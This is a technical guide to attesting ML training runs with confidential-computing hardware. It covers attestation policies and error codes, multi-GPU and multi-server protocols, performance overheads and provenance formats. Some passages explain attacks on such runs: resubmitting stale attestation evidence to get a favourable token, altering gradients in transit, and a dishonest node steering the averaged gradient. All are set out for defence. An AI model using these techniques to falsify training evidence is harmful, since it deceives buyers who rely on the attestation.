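NVIDIA's and Intel's tools both accept policies written in the policy language Rego. NVIDIA's command-line tool returns the error NVAT_RP_POLICY_MISMATCH when a report breaks the policy. The sample policy in NVIDIA's *Command Reference* requires secure boot and disabled debugging for every device in the list. Rego treats a rule about "every" item as true when the list is empty, so condition 1 specifies the number of GPUs.

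Changes between versions of the claims can also break a policy. In version 2.0, the claim that a RIM's signature was verified also meant that its version matched. Version 3.0 has a separate claim for the version, so a rule written for 2.0 may no longer check it. In Intel's sample token for a failed GPU, both RIM signatures are valid but both version matches are false. The token also gives `measres` as "comparison-fail", while NVIDIA's list for version 3.0 gives the failing value as "fail". A policy that rejects only "fail" would accept Intel's example, so the rule should require "success".

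Condition 8 requires the buyer to decide explicitly whether to accept old firmware on the processor. In Intel's sample of a combined token, the GPUs pass but the TDX platform is "OutOfDate", with six security advisories listed. The sample in Kostal and colleagues' draft also has an "OutOfDate" platform, yet its overall status is "affirming", so a buyer who reads only the overall status would not see that the platform is out of date. She should either require an up-to-date platform or name the advisories she will accept.

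The buyer needs to know which policy was applied, whoever applies it. According to Cohere, Intel's token contains the name and hash of the policy Intel applied. Intel would still sign the result if the firm registered a lenient policy, so the buyer has to compare the hash in the token with the hash of the agreed policy.

### What the failures look like

This table lists the error codes that NRAS returns, as given in NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. NRAS returns each one with an empty set of claims, so a program that checks only for false claims may miss the error.

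| Failure | What appears | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown driver version | Code 5009, RIM not found. The local Python tool reports that it couldn't fetch the RIM file | Look for the version in the RIM Service's list and install a supported one |
| Debug mode | `dbgstat` is "enabled", or the measurements don't match the RIMs | Restart the GPU in production mode and repeat the run |
| Stale nonce | Code 4010 if the evidence and the request contain different nonces; no error if both contain the old one | Compare `eat_nonce` with the expected value |
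| Revoked firmware | Code 5002, or a RIM certificate with the status "revoked" and a reason | Install a version that NVIDIA hasn't revoked |

The local tool gives the same message for a missing RIM as for a network fault, so the firm should test the connection before it replaces the driver. NRAS uses a separate code, 5008, when it can't download a RIM. If a revoked certificate belongs to a RIM, a new driver or VBIOS version solves the problem, but if it belongs to the GPU, NVIDIA advises replacing the device.

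A stale nonce is the easiest failure to miss. Suppose the GPU passes on 3 January, and the firm then puts it into debug mode for a run on 10 January. The firm submits the 3 January report with its original nonce. Because the two match, NRAS sets the nonce-match claim to true and signs a favourable token dated 10 January. NVIDIA's command-line tool supports such delayed checks because people have good reasons to verify saved evidence. The buyer can catch the substitution only by comparing `eat_nonce` with the value she calculated from the run's nonce and public key. Intel advises against using `eat_nonce` in its policies, so she should make the comparison in her own code.

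NVIDIA puts the RIM certificates of pre-release drivers on "certificate hold", a revocation it can reverse. NRAS passed these drivers until December 2024. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, they now fail unless the caller sends a header that permits them, in which case the claims should include the attestation warning. Under condition 7, the buyer rejects a run on a pre-release driver even if the firm used this header to make NRAS accept the driver.

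## Extending the claim to many GPUs and many nodes

When several GPUs train one model, each usually processes a different part of the batch and computes its own gradient, the direction in which to adjust every weight. At every step, the GPUs average their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, then all apply the same update. An attacker who can alter gradients in transit between GPUs can therefore change the model without changing the code, the data or any measurement.

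### GPUs in one server

GPUs in a server exchange gradients over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between its chips, and switch chips called NVSwitches route the traffic. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 have a multi-GPU confidential mode called Protected PCIe, in which the host assigns all eight GPUs and four NVSwitches to one confidential VM. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPUs encrypt their traffic with the processor but send data to each other unencrypted. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to gain speed. It also extended attestation to the switches, so a Hopper server produces 12 device reports as well as the processor's quote. The mode works only on air-cooled eight-GPU servers, and according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, it supports only one communication library, NVIDIA's NCCL.

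Since one VM controls every GPU and switch, other software on the host should be unable to access this traffic, but someone who can physically reach the server might. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink. It adds that few people have equipment to decode a proprietary link, that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and that a probe might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These obstacles matter less if the attacker is the prover, who can prepare the server for months before the run.

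The training program can catch some tampering itself. In a common form of all-reduce, the GPUs form a logical ring and pass partial sums around it until the sums include every GPU's contribution, then pass the finished sums around again. If an attacker alters a finished sum, some GPUs end up with different weights, which the program can detect by comparing hashes of the weights across GPUs. If the attacker alters a partial sum, all eight GPUs receive the same wrong total, so the hashes match and the check misses the change.

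Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware in NVLink itself, and one VM can have up to eight of them. Encryption alone wouldn't stop an attacker from altering a gradient, because he can flip bits in encrypted data without being able to read it. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how NVIDIA's scheme, AES-GCM, prevents this on the bus between the GPU and the CPU. Each message carries an authentication code, and the receiver rejects the data if the code doesn't match. The message counters also cause an error if an attacker resends the gradient from step 3,000 at step 3,001. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe NVLink traffic on Blackwell as integrity-protected too, but they tested only its speed, not its security.

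Driver support came later than the hardware. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink didn't show up in a confidential VM with eight GPUs, and NVIDIA promised support in a later release. A user then confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver 590. Asad and Grunseid used driver 595.71.05 to train a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s in one TDX machine, and training steps took about 13% longer than without protection. So the firm with the 8-billion-parameter model could run its original eight-GPU job if it found such a server. Its software couldn't use NVSwitch multicast, which sends one message to several GPUs at once, because confidential mode blocks it.

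### The detour between servers

Ordinary clusters use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. NVIDIA (2025) lists it as unsupported in its confidential modes, and Asad and Grunseid confirm that their B200 server blocked it.

The reason is that the network card is outside the protected boundary. A confidential GPU shares its encryption keys only with the driver inside the VM. If the card could access GPU memory directly, a device that nobody had attested could read the gradients and overwrite them. A gradient therefore has to take a longer route:

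1. The sending GPU encrypts the gradient and copies it to a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can also read.
2. The driver decrypts it into the VM's private memory.
3. Software in the VM encrypts it again for the network and puts it where the network card can read it.
4. The receiving VM decrypts it, and its driver passes it to the GPU through another encrypted bounce buffer.

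Confidential VMs on Asad and Grunseid's server also couldn't use pinned memory, which RDMA software normally relies on for fast transfers. Transfers between processor and GPU reached about 10 GB/s. Only about one processor core at a time does the encryption for each GPU, and adding threads didn't help. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure transfers between servers, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of 3 GB/s for confidential single-GPU cloud VMs, compared with 40 GB/s for ordinary ones. At those speeds, sending the 16 GB of gradients for the firm's model takes more than five seconds from a confidential VM, compared with 0.4 seconds from an ordinary one.

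The hardware doesn't perform step 3. Chrapek and colleagues point out that users have to add network protection such as IPsec themselves. If a training framework sends gradients between two attested servers without this protection, anyone on the network can alter them, and both servers will still produce valid evidence.

### TDISP and TDX Connect

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard for bringing a PCIe device inside a confidential VM's boundary. Once the VM has established trust in the device, the two can exchange data directly, without bounce buffers. A companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), protects the PCIe link in hardware. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports that Intel's TDX Connect implements TDISP 1.0. AMD's counterpart to TDX Connect is SEV-TIO.

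Asad and Grunseid expect that GPUDirect RDMA could work inside the boundary if both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP. But TDISP covers the connection between a device and its VM, not the cable to the next server, so the gradients would still need encryption on the network. The network card would also become part of the trusted computing base, so the buyer would need evidence about its firmware.

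TDISP needs a compatible processor and GPU, with supported firmware and drivers, and any PCIe switch between them must pass IDE traffic through. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur presented it as a future option for the B100 and B200. The following month, Chrapek and colleagues described Intel's and AMD's versions as still in development. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary support was not yet shipping on their stack, with a Xeon 6767P processor, B200 GPUs and version 2.0.14 of Intel's TDX module. A firm that wants direct transfers should ask the vendor to demonstrate them on the exact server, because support in each part doesn't guarantee that the parts work together.

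### Racks as one protected system

NVIDIA's newer approach enlarges the boundary. NVIDIA states that confidential computing covers its entire Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. In a briefing reported in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA executive called it the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment". Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the rack encrypts data on its high-speed links and provides hardware-level attestation.

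It is less clear what evidence the buyer receives. At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), NVIDIA presented its solution for multi-node confidential computing and listed attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and NVSwitches as one trusted system among the challenges of this design. The firm should ask whether the rack produces one signed report or a bundle of them, and whether the firm can download each device's raw report. NVIDIA also designs the rack's processors, so the buyer would no longer have evidence from a second chip maker.

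| | Hopper, Protected PCIe | Blackwell B200 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | Eight GPUs in one VM | Up to eight GPUs in one VM | 72 GPUs and 36 processors |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link to the processor | Encrypted, with bounce buffers | Encrypted, with bounce buffers until TDISP works | NVLink-C2C, a direct chip-to-chip link |
| Driver | 570 or later | 590 works with eight GPUs, according to a user | Ask NVIDIA |
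| Direct network transfers to GPU memory | Blocked | Blocked | Ask NVIDIA |

NVIDIA recommends firmware version 1.7.0 for Protected PCIe on Hopper servers because a fault in 1.6.0 can make a GPU disappear from the bus during boot.

### A protocol for 128 servers

Suppose a larger developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 128 servers, each with eight B200s in one confidential VM. Using Vera Rubin instead, a job with 1,024 GPUs would need 15 racks, so it has to cross a network on either kind of hardware. No vendor supplies a complete protocol for attesting a run across a network, but the developer can build one from the run keys and hashes that a single VM uses. Each VM is a node, and one also acts as coordinator.

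1. The developer publishes a job description with the number of nodes, the expected measurements, the acceptance policy, the dataset hash and the sampler's seed. All nodes use this description and the same public nonce.
2. Each node boots the same image, verifies its GPUs, generates its own run key and obtains a quote.
3. The coordinator collects the evidence, applies the acceptance policy and writes a member list, which gives each node's number and public key. It rejects any GPU certificate that appears twice, because otherwise eight genuine GPUs could provide reports for several servers.
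4. Each node repeats the check on the other 127 before it joins. The developer could save time by having nodes check only the coordinator, but then a single fault in the coordinator could admit a bad node.
5. The nodes open encrypted connections and accept only keys on the member list. This also blocks diversion attacks, because another machine running the same image has a different run key.
6. Each node hashes the training records it reads. At every checkpoint it also hashes its part of the weights and optimizer state.
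7. The coordinator combines these hashes with the evidence in a Merkle tree and signs the root as part of the training statement.

The tree has one leaf for each node:

   leaf_i = SHA-256(tag ‖ i ‖ SHA-256(E_i) ‖ D_i ‖ SHA-256(W_i))

E_i is node i's evidence, D_i is the multiset hash of its training records, and W_i is its part of the checkpoint. The node signs its leaf with its run key, so the coordinator can't forge one. A tree with 128 leaves has seven levels above them, so the buyer can confirm that a leaf belongs to the signed root with seven other hashes (224 bytes).

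The verifier has to check all 128 nodes before accepting the claim. If one node is bad and she checks ten at random, she has only an 8% chance of finding it.

To check the divided dataset, the coordinator multiplies the 128 multiset hashes and compares the product with the published reference. Each record's index must be its position in the whole dataset. If every node numbered its own records from 1, a host could swap record 5 on one node with record 5 on another without changing the product.

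A Merkle tree can also cover the pieces of each node's checkpoint. Spoczynski and Melara use such trees so that a verifier can rehash only the parts of a model that changed. They hash on the GPU because a CPU can take several minutes to hash a 100 GB model, but their design depends on TDX Connect to attest the GPU hashing in hardware.

### Counting and replacing evidence

The 128 servers produce 128 processor quotes and 1,024 GPU reports, for a total of 1,152 signed documents. A cluster of Hopper servers would add 512 switch reports. If all the GPUs have the same driver and VBIOS versions, two reference manifests are enough to check every GPU report, but each GPU's certificates still need their own revocation check.

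Suppose server 57 fails at step 6,500 and the last checkpoint is from step 6,000. The replacement boots the image, generates a new run key, and supplies one quote and eight GPU reports. The coordinator issues a second member list. The other 127 nodes check the replacement and reload the checkpoint, but keep their keys and evidence. The new evidence changes one leaf of the Merkle tree and the seven hashes above it.

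The developer must also keep the failed server's evidence, because that server contributed to every update up to step 6,000. The full record now has 129 quotes and 1,032 GPU reports, and the training statement has to specify which member list applied to which steps. The checkpoint also needs to include each node's unfinished multiset hash, because the replacement can't complete the hash for the current pass over the data without it.

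A software fault can have the same effect as a broken server. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, if the driver shuts down in confidential mode, it loses the keys it shares with the GPU, and the GPU has to reset before the two can establish new ones. Persistence mode keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU. If the driver stops anyway, the node should go through the same procedure as a replacement node, since its old GPU reports describe a session that no longer exists.

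### What one dishonest node can do

With N nodes, the update uses the average gradient:

   g = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N

With N nodes, a dishonest node can set the average gradient to any value t by sending N × t minus the sum of the other gradients. For example, suppose three honest nodes send 2, 3 and 1 for some weight. The fourth node can make the average −5 by sending −26, which brings the total to −20. The same formula works with 128 nodes. Without access to the other gradients, the node can still shift the average by any amount d by adding N × d to its own gradient.

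Training programs often limit the size of the gradient, but usually only after averaging, when the dishonest node has already chosen its direction. Discarding the highest and lowest values before averaging is more robust. In the example, this leaves 2 and 1, with an average of 1.5. But the program then needs each node's gradient separately, and a ring all-reduce passes on only sums. The method therefore requires much more network traffic.

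Attestation keeps out a node that boots the wrong software, but an intruder can still take over a node during the run, and each additional node gives the intruder another chance. If every node had an independent 0.1% chance of compromise, a cluster of 128 would have a 12% chance of at least one compromised node. The real risks aren't independent, because a bug in the shared image affects every node.

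Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work. They suggest that each node could return proofs for its part of the dataset, but say that corrupted nodes, resistance to arbitrary misbehaviour and the complexity of verification need more study. The protocol for 128 servers doesn't solve these problems. It identifies the machines that took part and the data they read, but relies on their software to compute and send correct gradients.

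### Chained records in VerifiableFL

The closest worked-out design comes from federated learning, in which several organizations train one model without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends the resulting update to a central model provider, which averages the updates and returns a new model for the next round. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) assumes that any participant may cheat, including the model provider, and aims to let an auditor detect cheating.

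One design runs each task in an exclave, a protected environment that guarantees the integrity of the computation but not its secrecy. The operator may read everything in it. The only secret is the key that signs the attestation reports, which is held in a separate security processor. By contrast, the 128-server protocol keeps run keys and network keys in the VM's memory, so an attacker who can read that memory can sign false statements or alter gradients in transit.

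For every task, the exclave produces a signed record containing a measurement of its code and hashes of its inputs and outputs. The auditor links two records when an output hash in one matches an input hash in the other, which produces a graph leading back from the final model:

- If someone alters an update after an organization has trained it, the hashes don't match and the graph has a missing link.
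- If the model provider drops an organization's update, the averaging record has one input too few.
- If an organization changes its dataset between rounds, the dataset's hash changes.
- If an organization skips a required step, such as adding noise for privacy, the graph lacks that step's record.

Guo and colleagues note that robust averaging needs most participants to be honest, while these records remain reliable no matter how many cheat. But each record proves only that at least one run of the code produced the output, so an organization can still repeat its training and choose among the results.

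Current AMD processors can't run a true exclave. An SEV-SNP machine uses a secret key in its own memory to communicate with the security processor, and Guo and colleagues propose replacing this key with a protected memory page. Only AMD can make that firmware change, so they tested the design with a virtual TPM instead. In their largest language-model test, they trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in ten rounds on four Azure machines with one H100 each. The records cover code and data but don't include GPU reports, so a developer who adopted the design would have to add them.

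Auditing takes little compute or storage. For 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, a small VM verified the signatures on synthetic records and built the graph in 19 seconds. The records took up 162 MB. Hashing is slower, at 687 milliseconds per gigabyte. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a resumable checkpoint is about 980 GB, and each node could hash its 7.7 GB share in about five seconds.

Gradients are a harder case than federated updates because the 128 servers average them at every step rather than once a round. The model's gradients take up 140 GB at two bytes each, and a node that hashed them all at the measured speed would add more than a minute and a half to each step. The developer could instead record only the model's state at each checkpoint, but the integrity of the gradients between checkpoints would still depend on keeping the network keys secret.

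## What attested training costs

Attested training takes longer than ordinary training for three reasons. The machine runs more slowly in confidential mode, the program has to hash its inputs and outputs, and the processor and GPUs have to produce signed reports. For a long job on several GPUs, confidential mode usually causes the largest slowdown, which was between 11% and 24% in tests on NVIDIA's B200. Producing the reports takes about a second. Hashing can add almost no time or several percent, depending mainly on how the program reads its data and saves its checkpoints.

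### Running in confidential mode

The most useful figures come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with a commercial interest in low numbers. But their method was careful. They ran each training job twice on the same server, with the same disks and eight B200s, once with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode on and once with both off.

| Model and number format | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Slowdown |
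|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. FP8 is a one-byte number format. Asad and Grunseid's headline range of 10% to 13% leaves out the FP8 result.

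The arithmetic hardly slows down, because the numbers stay inside the GPU. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication on the newer B300 runs at 99.8% of normal speed. The delay comes when GPUs exchange data. In the dense runs, the training software split each layer's weights over all eight GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. Each GPU computed part of a layer's result, and the GPUs had to add their parts together before the next layer could start. This exchange happened for every layer at every step, and in confidential mode the GPUs had to encrypt everything they sent. The mixture-of-experts model needs a different exchange, called an all-to-all, to send tokens to the GPUs that hold the right experts.

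Asad and Grunseid also measured these exchanges separately, on four B200s. They report a 10% loss of bandwidth for both all-reduce and all-to-all, but in their own data all-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a 15.7% loss, and all-to-all fell from 149 to 130 GB/s, a 12.8% loss.

The raw figures, which show bandwidth falling by 15.7% rather than 10%, fit the training results better. A 10% fall would make transfers take 11% longer, which couldn't cause the 13% slowdown in bf16 even if the GPUs did nothing but communicate. A 15.7% fall makes transfers take 19% longer, which would explain the bf16 result if the GPUs spent about 70% of each step waiting for all-reduces. It still can't explain the 24% slowdown in FP8, so something else probably contributes. The cause may be the delay on small messages between GPUs, which rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

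Another possible explanation for the FP8 result, from Asad and Grunseid, is that FP8 shortens the step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. In their data, however, FP8 steps were longer than bf16 steps even without protection. Their advice to train in bf16 is sound for this model either way.

The firm with the 8-billion-parameter model would probably lose less than 13% on such a server. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, enough for the 128 GB that full fine-tuning with Adam needs, with room left for intermediate results. Each GPU can therefore train a complete copy of the model and exchange gradients only once per step. At the measured all-reduce speeds, encryption would add about 16 milliseconds to the exchange of 16 GB of gradients, which is less than 1% of a two-second step.

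Training on a single GPU involves no such exchange, and most of the remaining slowdown comes from sending commands to the GPU. The CPU launches a series of small programs, called kernels, on the GPU, and confidential mode increases the time to launch each one from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. If a training step launches 10,000 kernels and the GPU has to wait for every launch, the added delay is 0.12 seconds, or about 2% of a five-second step. A CUDA graph can reduce this delay by recording a sequence of kernels and launching them with one command. In a synthetic test that imitated a model generating text, a graph reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

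Vendors often quote lower figures that come from running models rather than training them. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, and Asad and Grunseid likewise found a loss of only 1% to 3% for well-configured inference. A firm that budgets for multi-GPU training on that basis could be short by several days of GPU time. (The Oasis Labs timing is just as unhelpful in the other direction, because that job lasted only seconds.)

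### Hopper estimates and the gap for clusters

Published figures for training on several Hopper GPUs show a far greater slowdown, but they describe a configuration that NVIDIA's Hopper servers don't use. For *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote their own GPU code to encrypt traffic between GPUs, because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported several confidential GPUs in one VM. With four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters.

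The number of messages explains most of this. PyTorch, the training library, normally sends gradients in small pieces while the GPU is still computing the rest. For GPT-2-XL, it used 142 all-reduces per step. In a ring of n GPUs, each all-reduce requires every GPU to encrypt or decrypt 4 × (n − 1) times, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 142 × 12 = 1,704 of these operations per step. When Lee and colleagues sent the gradients in about nine large pieces instead, the slowdown fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times.

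These slowdowns don't apply to either kind of NVIDIA server, because Hopper's Protected PCIe mode skips this encryption and Blackwell does it in hardware. NVIDIA advertises full eight-GPU performance for Protected PCIe. Lee and colleagues checked their code against only one real confidential H100, so they couldn't check traffic between GPUs. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) looked for earlier benchmarks and found only one multi-GPU Hopper study, which relied on emulation. A firm that rents a Hopper server should time a few hundred steps of its own job with confidential mode on and off. If the confidential run is much slower, the firm can easily try sending gradients in larger pieces.

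Even less is known about the slowdown when training runs across several servers. Asad and Grunseid left transfers between servers out of their measurements, and Lee and colleagues only predicted that encryption on the processor would become the main bottleneck. The slowdown could be severe, because the gradients can't go straight from GPU memory to the network card. At the speeds Chrapek and colleagues give, a confidential cloud VM would take 47 seconds to send the 140 GB of gradients from a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 3.5 seconds for an ordinary VM. The developer with 128 servers should test two of them before renting the rest.

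### Hashing the data and producing quotes

Chantasantitam and colleagues timed PAL\*M's hashing on one H100, averaging five runs of each experiment. They tested datasets loaded into protected memory and datasets read from disk one record at a time.

| Job | Dataset | Without hashing | With hashing | Reported overhead | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | In memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.014% | 0.01% |
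| Training GPT-2 | On disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.61% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | In memory | 268.30 min | 268.81 min | 0.19% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | On disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.40% | 1.4% |
| Preprocessing text | In memory | 236.66 s | 237.70 s | 0.44% | 0.4% |
| Preprocessing text | On disk | 236.12 s | 378.62 s | 37.64% | 60% |

The last two columns differ because the researchers divided the added time by the total time with hashing, rather than by the time without it. This makes little difference when the overhead is small, but the reported overhead of about 38% for preprocessing means that the job took 60% longer. The highest overhead they reported for fine-tuning was 2.27%, for Phi-4-Mini with its dataset on disk, although the times they list for that run give 1.4%.

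The multiset hash adds about 2.4 milliseconds to each record read from disk, whatever the program does with the record afterwards. This makes little difference when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, which takes 311 milliseconds per record. It matters more in preprocessing, which takes only about 4 milliseconds per record, but a firm needs to preprocess a dataset only once, however many models it trains on the result. A multiset hash based on elliptic curves cut the hashing overhead by 47% in one test.

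In the running example, three passes over 52,000 records would add about six minutes if the program read them from disk. The dataset is less than 90 MB, so hashing it in memory would take well under a second. In PAL\*M's in-memory Llama run, the 15 GB base model probably accounted for most of the 29 seconds of hashing.

All of these runs, including those without hashing, used a TDX VM with the GPU in confidential mode. PAL\*M's percentages therefore exclude the slowdown from confidential mode, which a firm must add to estimate the total. If confidential mode made a job take 13% longer and hashing data from disk added another 5.9%, the job would take 1.13 × 1.059 = 1.20 times as long as an ordinary run.

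Producing both the processor's quote and the GPU's report took between 0.7 and 1.6 seconds. The time didn't depend on the size of the model or the dataset, since the hardware signs only a short digest. Asad and Grunseid didn't time attestation on their eight-GPU server, which has to produce eight GPU reports and would take longer if the program requested them one after another. Even ten seconds would be negligible at the start of a run that lasts several days.

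### Hashing checkpoints

The program has to hash each new checkpoint, and checkpoints are much larger than the firm's dataset. A checkpoint that can resume full fine-tuning is about 112 GB. PAL\*M took about 27 seconds to hash a 15 GB model, or 0.55 GB per second. At that speed, hashing a resumable checkpoint takes about 203 seconds. If training stops during hashing, hashing a checkpoint every hour takes 5.6% of the firm's GPU time, as much as PAL\*M's overhead for training from disk.

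Faster software would reduce the hashing time to 77 seconds, based on the 687 milliseconds per gigabyte that Guo and colleagues' federated-learning system took. The firm can also hash the pieces of the checkpoint in parallel, because its manifest lists each one separately. Eight processes hashing 14 GB each can finish in about 10 seconds.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) proposes hashing on the GPU instead. Hashing GPT-2-XL on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm, while saving the model took 34 seconds. An ordinary SHA-256 hash must process a file in order because each step needs the previous step's result. Sentry splits the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes them in parallel on separate GPU threads, and combines the results in a Merkle tree. On an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU without confidential mode, this was up to 52.4 times as fast as SHA-256 on the CPU. The best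 version hashes the weights in place in GPU memory and needs 54 MB of extra space for GPT-2-XL. A simpler version first copies the weights into one continuous block, which takes another 8.6 GB.

If a confidential GPU achieved the same speed-up, the 77 seconds would shrink to less than two. Spoczynski and Melara also expect GPU hashing to take only seconds for a model of about this size. The firm would need to make a few changes before using Sentry's method:

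- The root of the tree differs from the SHA-256 hash of the saved file. The training statement has to name the tree format and block size so that the buyer can repeat the calculation.
- The tree covers the weights but not the rest of the file, such as the header that names each layer. The program should hash those parts on the processor.
- Sentry copies the private signing key to the GPU and signs there. The firm should send the 32-byte root back to the VM and sign it with the run key, which then stays in the VM's memory.

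Even if the GPU hashes the checkpoint, the checkpoint still has to cross the encrypted bus to reach the disk. At the 10 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured, copying 112 GB takes about 11 seconds from one GPU, or less than two if each of eight GPUs sends a different eighth. Once the copy is in the VM's protected memory, training can continue while the CPU hashes the copy. The VM needs enough spare memory to hold the whole checkpoint until the hash is finished and the file is on disk.

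### The bill for a 30-day job

Suppose the firm has a job that would take 30 days on an ordinary eight-GPU B200 server, and confidential mode slows it by the full 13%. The job would then take 30 × 1.13 = 33.9 days and use 749 more GPU-hours. With the 24% slowdown measured for FP8, it would take 37.2 days.

With a 112 GB checkpoint every hour, the program makes about 814 checkpoints in 33.9 days. The table shows how much time they add if training stops for each one.

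| Work | Time per checkpoint | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing in one process at PAL\*M's speed | 203 s | 46 hours |
| Hashing in one process at Guo and colleagues' speed | 77 s | 17 hours |
| Hashing in eight processes at Guo and colleagues' speed | 10 s | 2.2 hours |
| Producing a fresh quote and GPU report | 1 s | 14 minutes |

Hashing with a single slow process would add almost two days to the run, about half as much as confidential mode adds. Using eight processes would remove nearly all of that delay, so the firm has little reason to adopt GPU hashing for hourly checkpoints. GPU hashing would be more useful to a developer who wanted to hash the weights or gradients at every step. Getting a fresh quote for every checkpoint would add only a few minutes to the run, which is too little to justify relying on the run key alone.

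### Tuning without a profiler

Confidential mode also makes slow training harder to diagnose. Engineers normally use a profiler to see how long each kernel takes. NVIDIA disables all of the H100's performance counters in confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer secret data. Asad and Grunseid found similar restrictions on the B200, where NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still ran but with GPU kernel tracing disabled.

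The usual GPU timers are unreliable and can even report negative durations. Some libraries time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, so a faulty timer can leave a job running a slow version for weeks. Asad and Grunseid replaced these timers with a clock register on the GPU, and measured overall speed by how much work the program completed in a given time.

GPU debug mode restores some of the detail, but it adds overhead, and a buyer who follows the acceptance policy will reject any run that used it. The firm should therefore profile in a separate run and discard the resulting checkpoint. It can tune the arithmetic in an ordinary run on the same server, but it has to test in confidential mode to find delays in communication or kernel launches, because those delays appear in that mode.

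Short tests can also be misleading. Asad and Grunseid found that an earlier job could leave a confidential GPU in a bad state where it appeared fully busy but ran more slowly. In one early test, they measured a 16% slowdown on a workload whose true slowdown was 2%. After that, they rebooted before every measurement. The firm should also reboot before its real run, because a reboot halfway through would require a new run key, new evidence and another link in the chain of statements.

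## Publishing the claim as an in-toto or SLSA statement

If the firm wrote its training statements in its own format, every buyer would need special software to read them. Two open-source projects have written formats that software publishers can use to show how they built a program. in-toto defines a signed statement about a file. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) defines a record of how the file was built, which goes inside an in-toto statement. A training run fits these formats reasonably well if the firm treats it as a build whose output is a checkpoint.

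### The statement and its envelope

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* describes a JSON object with four fields. `_type` identifies the format and its version. `subject` lists the files that the statement is about, each with one or more hashes and an optional name. `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim, and `predicate` contains the claim itself.

A consumer matches subjects by hash alone, and one matching hash is enough. If the firm lists both a SHA-256 hash and a hash from an older, broken scheme, an attacker only has to match the broken one. The buyer should therefore compare SHA-256 hashes and ignore the rest.

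The firm should list a single subject in the statement, the manifest that covers every file it ships. A statement can have several subjects, but if the firm listed each file separately, a buyer who looked up one file of weights would find a match even if somebody had replaced the tokenizer.

The statement has no signature of its own. That comes from an envelope format called DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. In *DSSE Envelope* (2024), the envelope is a JSON object with the statement in base64 (a way of writing bytes as text), a label for the type of content, and a list of signatures. Sigstore's *package dsse*, from an open-source project for signing software, defines the exact bytes to sign:

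   DSSEv1 ‖ length of type ‖ type ‖ length of payload ‖ payload

with a space between each pair of items. According to Google Cloud's *Grafeas v1 API*, the type for an in-toto statement is always `application/vnd.in-toto+json`, which has 28 characters. For a statement of 1,500 bytes, the signed string therefore begins `DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 1500`. Signing the type stops an attacker from presenting the payload as some other kind of document. The signature covers the payload's bytes, so the two sides don't have to agree on how to space or order the JSON, but the buyer's software must read the same bytes whose signature it checked. The envelope also has a key identifier, which the signature doesn't cover, so the buyer can use it only as a hint.

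### A training run in SLSA's fields

SLSA's provenance format has two parts. The build definition lists what went into the build, and the run details describe one execution of it.

| Field | Purpose in SLSA | Entry for the firm's run |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` (in the in-toto statement) | The build's output | Hash of the checkpoint's manifest |
| `buildType` | The template for the build, with instructions for starting one | A page describing the firm's fine-tuning job |
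| `externalParameters` | Settings from outside the build platform | Hash of the training configuration; the nonce |
| `internalParameters` | Settings that the platform chooses | Left empty |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Files that the build used | Hashes of the base model and the dataset |
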